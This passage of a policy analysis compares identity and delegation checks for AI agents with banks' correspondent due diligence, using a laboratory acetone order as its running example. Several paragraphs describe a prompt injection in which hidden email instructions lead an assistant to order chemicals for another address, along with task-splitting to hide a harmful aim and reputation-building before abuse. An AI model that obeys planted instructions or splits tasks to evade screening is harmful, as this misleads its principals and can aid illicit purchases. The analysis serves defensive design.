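- Liu and Yuan (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens*, proposed a way to carry the history of an A2A call in an OAuth token, but the draft expired in April 2026.
- A broader draft on how agents should prove their identity and permissions was still a draft in July, according to the IETF (2026).

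In August 2026 AGNTCY published an example of a token that would tie a person, two agents and a permitted action to a single A2A task, but said its software did not issue such tokens. The software could verify who had published an agent and control which tools the agent used.

Many companies have not yet done the simpler part, which is to identify the agent itself. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared keys. If ten of the purchasing company's agents used the same key, the supplier could not tell which one had placed the order. Dalugoda cites an index of 30 agent systems in use, only one of which signed its requests cryptographically.

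### Four facts about a delegated task

Much of the confusion about agent identity comes from treating four facts as one. A signature can establish some of them much better than others.

| Fact | In the example | What a valid signature can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent called | The procurement agent | That the caller held a particular key | How the agent will behave, or whether someone has tampered with its instructions |
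| Who authorised it | The lecturer, within the university's purchasing rules | That a key holder granted certain permissions | That this person had the right to grant them |
| Who started the task | The lecturer | That the issuer named her at the start and nobody has changed the name | That she really made the request |
| What the task is for | Teaching | That someone stated this purpose and nobody has changed the wording | That the statement is true |

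A signature is most useful for identifying the caller, if the recipient knows whose key it is. Otsuka and colleagues warn that even then, authentication verifies the agent but not what it is trying to do. The procurement agent can present a valid credential just after a malicious web page has changed its goal.

Authorisation depends on facts outside the token. If the lecturer left the university this morning, a token she approved yesterday afternoon may still pass every check. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in payments, where an agent can produce a valid signature after the person behind it has lost the authority to spend. They work for a company that sells a remedy, but the problem is real and older than AI.

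The person who authorised an agent may not be the one who started its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses separate records of who passed authority to whom and where the content came from. The distinction matters in prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Suppose an email to the lecturer contains hidden instructions for her assistant to order acetone for a different address. She authorised the assistant to buy supplies, and if it already holds a token for that purpose, it can add a genuine hop for the new order. The chain would lead the supplier back to the lecturer, although a stranger started the task.

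The purpose of a task is the hardest fact to establish, but a system can enforce part of it by turning it into limits on what the agent does. In Muruaga's design, whoever starts the session declares which actions and resources the task needs, and software outside the AI model blocks everything else. Muruaga tested this by inserting harmful actions into agents' work, as if an attacker had already taken control of the model. Declared limits cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 percent, and of manipulative ones from 90.5 to 12.1 percent. The full system also lowered agents' scores on legitimate work, by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

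Limits of this kind could restrict the lecturer's order to 20 litres from an approved supplier, delivered to the university's own address. They would block the order in the planted email because its delivery address is different. The supplier still could not tell from these limits whether the acetone would reach the teaching lab after delivery.

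## How far the banking remedies carry over to agents

Standards writers and researchers disagree about how much of a delegation chain an agent should check before it acts. They take roughly three positions: check only the caller, check how well the other party supervises the parties beyond it, or verify the whole chain back to a person. Each position has a counterpart in banking. The parallels with correspondent banking are inferences, as are the comparisons based on the laboratory order.

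### Check only the caller

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives a simple example of this position. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to carry it out. The bookkeeping agent has to check only that the request came from an authorised payer, and the banking agent has to check only that it came from an authorised bookkeeper. Only the banking agent can move money, so a thief who took over the bookkeeping agent could not pay anyone directly.

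The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens comes close to the same position. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) lets a token list everyone who has acted on a task, but a service deciding whether to grant access may consider only the token's main entries and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". In the laboratory order, the supplier could consider the lecturer, whom the token names as its subject, and the procurement agent that called. It could see that her assistant had also handled the order, but could not reject the token for that reason, even if it distrusted the company that runs the assistant.

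The nearest banking counterpart to an agent that checks only its immediate caller is what Senate investigators found in US banks before 2001. A valid foreign licence was usually enough, and banks rarely asked whether a client served other banks. Bank regulators no longer accept this. Checking only the immediate caller works if every agent in the chain does it properly, but the banking agent in O'Reilly's example cannot know whether the bookkeeping agent did.

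The article's author doesn't seem to think it is enough either, because the article calls for a verifiable chain back to a human decision. The author is developing the Agent Identity Protocol, which would provide such a chain, and so has a stake in the answer.

### Check how well the other party supervises

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes an intermediate position, starting from the party that hands out the work. Suppose agent A delegates a task to B, which delegates part of it to C. A may have no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its suppliers. So B monitors C and sends A a short signed report on C's performance. The report might record that C finished its part, with a quality score of 0.87 and five hours of processor time used. A monitors B's ability to monitor C, rather than C itself, with help from a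 trusted third party that certifies B's methods. The paper calls this "transitive accountability via attestation".

The banking counterpart is due diligence on a respondent, in which the New York bank examines the regional bank's controls rather than the trading company. But the New York bank looks up the chain, towards whoever sent the payment, while A looks down it. To apply the idea to its agent, the supplier would have to judge how well the purchasing company vets its clients, a reversal that Tomašev and colleagues do not propose.

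The idea works less well for a supplier than for a delegator. A delegator can inspect the work it gets back, so if B reports excellent results and the work is full of mistakes, A has a reason to doubt B's reports. The supplier gets only an order, and may never learn whether the acetone reached a teaching lab. The delegator also has a reason to look for poor work because it is paying for it, whereas the supplier, like a correspondent bank, is being paid and may lose a sale if it looks too closely.

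A supplier that wanted to try this could copy the better correspondents by asking the purchasing company which clients may order solvents, how it confirms that they are real laboratories, and whether other purchasing companies can order through it. The supplier could then ask to see the original requests behind ten past orders chosen at random, because Danske's correspondents found that answers alone were not reliable, even from a large, supervised bank.

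### Verify the chain back to a person

Surapani and colleagues argue for a higher standard, under which every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 primary sources and found that few documented deployments reliably met all three conditions.

Some standards writers are working on the first condition. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) aim to fix the weakness in the older standard by letting a recipient validate the path a task has taken. One of them works at JPMorgan Chase, a large correspondent bank. A June 2026 version distinguishes "declared" chains from "verified" ones and lets companies disclose all the earlier actors, some of them, or only the current one.

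IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), another draft, requires less. In its example, Alice authorises an agent to book a business trip, and the request passes from her employer's systems to a booking company's. Each company replaces the token with its own, but Alice remains the named subject. As under the travel rule, the recipient sees a name but relies on the last company to have copied it correctly. A verified chain would give the recipient more assurance than the travel rule gives a correspondent.

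| Position | What the supplier would check in the laboratory order | Closest banking counterpart | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only the caller | The purchasing company's credential | Accepting a foreign bank's licence before 2001 | The purchasing company serves anyone who pays |
| Check the caller's supervision | How the purchasing company vets its clients | Due diligence on a respondent | The purchasing company lies about its vetting |
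| Verify the chain to a person | Signed records leading back to the lecturer | The travel rule, with proof that nobody changed the name | The first company names the wrong person |

Tracing a task to a person takes much less work than learning about that person. Software can check a chain of signatures in milliseconds and find that it ends with "user 48213". To find out whether user 48213 teaches chemistry, someone has to look at employment records or call the university. Requiring every supplier to do this for every order would be the agents' version of "know your customer's customer", which bank regulators have declined to require.

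The person at the end of the chain may also have had little control over what happened. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into delegation chains merely to absorb blame. If the lecturer approved an order for 20 litres and agents changed it to 60, even a perfect record would trace the order to her, but most of the responsibility would not be hers.

### Operators without licences

Due diligence on a respondent works partly because the respondent is a licensed business that would lose a great deal if correspondents cut it off. Agents have no such status. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent has no legal personhood, and that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once. Unless an identity is tied to particular hardware, nobody can ensure that it belongs to only one copy. They cite an analysis of corporate systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human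 one.

This makes the problem harder, because exclusion deters only those who cannot easily come back. In the ABLV example, the regional bank stood to lose so much that even a small chance of being caught would deter it. Suppose an agent's operator earns $200 from an illicit order and can replace a banned identity for $100. The operator would still make $100 per order even if the supplier caught it every time.

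Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring agents to deposit money before they start a task and forfeit it if they break the agreement. Their proposal is for agents that accept work, but a supplier could also require a deposit from agents that send it. With $10,000 at stake, the $200 order would no longer be profitable once the chance of being caught exceeded 2 percent. But an honest small laboratory may not have $10,000 to spare.

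A good record can take the place of a deposit, but it is easier to fake. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can build its reputation by taking only simple, low-risk tasks. A buying agent might order flasks 500 times without trouble and then order acetone for a drug maker. They suggest separate credentials for separate kinds of work, so that a good record with flasks would count for little when the agent ordered solvents.

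The contrast with banking is smaller if the supplier looks at the company behind the agent. The purchasing company is registered, has a bank account and would lose business if chemical suppliers stopped serving it. A licence also guaranteed less about a bank than one might expect, since Hanover Bank held one while operating from its owner's home. Suppliers could therefore refuse risky tasks from any agent that has no identifiable company behind it. Applying this rule to every task would shut out individuals who run their own agents.

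### Tasks in ordinary language

A payment message has fixed fields, so a bank's software can detect that the sender's address is missing. A task has no standard contents to check against. Bank rules also forbid stripping information from a payment message, but shortening a request is often part of an agent's job. The lecturer's assistant left out the teaching lab because it was summarising, and an assistant trying to hide the purpose could have sent the same words.

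An intermediary can also divide a task. Tomašev and colleagues observe that someone with a harmful aim can split a task into parts that each look harmless, so that the aim shows only when the results are combined. Launderers split payments too, but a bank can add up the amounts. There is no similar way to add up an order for acetone, a question about evaporation and a garage booking, because they have no common unit.

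Open-ended text also makes the problem harder for agents than for banks. The words in a task may change what an agent does, as in prompt injection, whereas a payment message cannot change how a bank's sanctions filter works.

In two respects, however, tasks written as text are easier to screen than payments. First, a task usually reveals more about what someone wants. The New York bank sees $250,000 going to a supplier, while the supplier's agent sees an order for 60 litres of a solvent that drug makers use. Second, some requests are harmful whoever makes them, and an agent can refuse those without knowing anything about the chain of delegation.

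The agent can also easily ask a question before it acts, whereas a correspondent usually gets its answer after the money has gone. But agents need to recognise when to ask. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that an agent carries out without much thought. They say that current AI systems comply with most requests that don't trigger a safety filter, so a long chain of agents can pass along a slightly wrong or harmful request without any of them questioning it. They want agents to stop and query a request that is technically allowed but ambiguous in context. If agents did this too often, people would start approving everything, so Tomašev and colleagues would reserve these queries for uncertain or serious cases.

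Suppliers could restore some of the advantages of fixed fields for the riskiest tasks. Any order for a listed chemical might have to state the final user, the purpose and the delivery address in separate fields that intermediaries must pass on unchanged. The rest of the request could stay in ordinary language. This would work like the banks' travel rule, but only for certain kinds of task, and it would also depend on the first company filling in the fields honestly.

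### Profiles of expected tasks

A correspondent compares payments with a forecast. Doing the same with tasks is about as feasible for a specialised agent as for a correspondent, but much harder for a general-purpose one. A chemical supplier can easily establish that the purchasing company normally orders 600 litres of acetone a month, mostly at the start of term. A general-purpose assistant may write a poem, cancel a subscription and analyse a contract in one morning, so almost any task would fit its profile.

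Agents can also make customer profiles that already work less reliable. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov, a consultant, gives the example of a customer whose AI assistant checks her current account every day and moves anything above $2,000 into savings. He warns that constant automatic transfers could disrupt monitoring that banks built around human habits. The problem may fade as banks gather data on how agents behave. But a company can change its agent's model or instructions overnight, and a profile built on last month's behaviour may then produce many false alarms.

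The supplier's record of the purchasing company has the same weakness as a nested bank account, because one client's suspicious order can go unnoticed among the other clients' orders. A drug maker could also buy small amounts from 20 suppliers, each of which would see an ordinary customer. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents, and bank supervisors have not solved it either.

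### Proof that a record is unchanged

Signed records are the clearest advantage agents have over banks. Banks could have used the same mathematics, but thousands of institutions built their payment systems without it. Companies that run agents can still build in signed records before their habits become hard to change.

Signed records make the problem easier when an intermediary is dishonest. They would have done much to prevent the stripping cases if the American banks had rejected messages without a valid original signature. They help less when the first party lies. Danske's false answers came from the bank itself, so a signature would only have made it easier to prove who gave them. A supplier would also need to require signed records, because a dishonest agent could otherwise omit them and claim to have started the task itself.

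### Companies that resell models and computing

Nested access already exists in AI. Cloud companies rent out computing power, and model developers sell access to their models. Some buyers resell what they buy to their own customers, who may be resellers themselves. The original provider sees the first reseller's account and the traffic through it, but may not know who the final customers are.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American providers of computing infrastructure to identify their foreign customers and the people who own or control them (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024). Before opening an account, the provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would then have to verify the customer's identity.

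Foreign resellers would have to do the same for their own customers. The American provider would have to:

- make sure that each foreign resel­ler has a written identification programme and follows it;
- give the government a list of its foreign resellers, and certify their programmes every year;
- produce a reseller's written programme within ten days if the government asks for it;
- take steps to close a reseller's account if evidence shows that the reseller is not following its programme or not trying in good faith to prevent malicious use;
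- end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problems.

This mostly matches the second position, because the provider reviews the reseller's customer checks but leaves the customer files with the reseller. It is stricter in some ways than the US rules for banks, because it covers foreign resellers in general and sets a deadline for ending a bad relationship. Commerce's definition of a foreign reseller seems broad enough to include one that buys from another reseller, but the American provider would have to discover that the second reseller exists.

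The proposal would also give Commerce a power much like the one in Section 311. If Commerce found reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign person or country was using American computing services for malicious cyber activity, it could order providers to take special measures. Commerce could also exempt a provider that ran a good programme for detecting abuse, which would let the provider replace some identity checks with monitoring. Bank regulators have not allowed that substitution for a bank's direct customers.

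The Commerce Department had not finalised the rule when a research database collected its text in March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, written in 2026 or later by a company that sells identity checks, still describes the final rule as forthcoming. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that such requirements were costly, especially burdensome for small businesses, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. It wanted the government to promote good security practices instead. The complaint about small businesses fits the evidence from banking, where the fixed cost of checks fell hardest on small accounts.

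Even a final rule might not reach companies that resell access to models. The definition covers services that give customers computing resources on which they can run software they choose. Renting a server clearly fits that definition, but sending questions to a model that another company runs may not.

In 2025 and 2026, model providers complained in general terms that resellers were selling access to customers in places the providers do not serve, sometimes using large numbers of accounts to avoid detection. The providers' motives are partly commercial, since a rival can use a model's answers to train a competing one. But their position resembles that of a correspondent bank with an undisclosed nested bank. If a reseller sends 10,000 customers' requests through one account, the provider cannot easily tell whether 200 worrying questions came from one customer or from 200 different customers.

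A model provider does have one advantage over a correspondent bank, because its own computers process the requests. It can look for attempts to build a weapon without knowing who is asking, if its privacy commitments allow this. A company that rents out servers usually sees much less of what its customers do with them.

The US government has since acted on a narrower question, Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows a data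 centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

The test is based on the customer's ultimate parent, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It also counts the combined computing power of data centres that work as one, so there is less benefit in dividing a large purchase among several sites. However, the exporter may be several steps away from the people who rent the computers. Because the duty depends on what the exporter knows, it could reward exporters that avoid asking, unless officials treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The rule does not replace the 2024 proposal, which would apply to foreign customers in general.

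### Who should pay for harm

Suppose the 60 litres of acetone reach a drug maker, and someone dies in a fire. The lecturer, the software company, the purchasing company and the supplier each had some part in the order. Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, so a court would have to apply older rules. Gorelov expects uncertainty even in consumer banking, where US rules may not require a bank to cover losses caused by an agent that its customer authorised, and some liability could shift to the company that supplies the agent.

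Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts. If A delegates a task to B, B passes it to C, and C's mistake causes A a loss, A claims from B and B claims from C, so nobody can avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor. For long chains they add "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything done further down the chain, or stop and get new authority from the human.

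This rule, too, applies to work going down the chain. An upstream version would have the purchasing company guarantee its clients' orders and pay if one of them misused the acetone. There is a good case for this, because the purchasing company can find out more about its clients than the supplier can. But a guarantee is worth little if the company has no money, and someone who died in the fire had no contract with anyone in the chain. Compulsory insurance might help with both problems, though insurers would need some way to estimate the risk.

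A stronger rule would be strict liability, under which the operator of the agent that finally acts pays for the harm even if the operator was careful. This would give the supplier a reason to find out who wanted the acetone. Courts would also not have to decide how much checking is enough, the question that troubled Westpac.

### When refusing is cheaper than checking

The banking record suggests that operators facing strict liability might refuse small or unknown callers. In an invented example, an operator earns $2 per task and must pay for any harm its callers cause, which averages $3 per task for unknown callers. A thorough check of a caller costs $5,000 a year and reduces the expected harm to 50 cents per task, while strict limits on what the caller may request cost nothing and reduce it to 80 cents.

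| The operator's choice | Yearly result, caller with 1,000 tasks | Yearly result, caller with 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without checks | −$1,000 | −$100,000 |
| Accept after a thorough check | −$3,500 | $145,000 |
| Accept with strict limits | $1,200 | $120,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

If the operator can only check a caller or refuse it, it will accept the large caller and turn the small one away, because a caller would need to send about 3,300 tasks a year to make the check worthwhile. Correspondents dropped small banks for the same reason.

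Refusing tasks may be best for society if the operator has no cheaper way to prevent the harm and the tasks are worth little to the callers. But the operator, like a correspondent bank, has no reason to consider what honest callers lose. It would be more willing to serve them under a fault-based rule, which would make it pay for harm only if it skipped reasonable checks. If a $300 check counted as reasonable for a small caller, the operator would earn $1,700 a year, but victims would bear any harm the check failed to prevent.

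Limits do better in the example because they reduce the harm without the cost of an investigation. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar approach called "graduated authority", in which less trusted agents face transaction value caps and compulsory oversight, and earn more freedom over time. In the laboratory order, the supplier might sell an unknown caller two litres of acetone but ask for evidence before selling 60. Banks can restrict an account too, but a correspondent gains less from doing so if it has to pay a large fixed cost before opening the account.

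Limits fail if a caller can create new identities freely. One caller could pose as thirty buyers and order two litres under each name, so the supplier would need some evidence that the buyers were different people. It could accept a verified company or a bank card as evidence for small orders, and save the expensive checks for large ones.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that if thorough verification is expensive, poorer users may have to rely on unchecked agents, and operators competing on price may skip the checks. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and compulsory checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. These aims can conflict, because a compulsory check raises the cost of serving a small caller unless someone else pays for it. A shared certificate that many suppliers accepted would help. If it cut the cost of checking the small caller from $5,000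 to $1,000, the operator in the example would earn $500 a year by serving that caller.

Without such help, small operators would probably not disappear. They could send their tasks through a large intermediary that suppliers already trusted, for the same reasons that small banks nest. The supplier would then see one familiar caller instead of hundreds of unknown ones, and would depend on that caller to notice which operator was buying for a drug maker.
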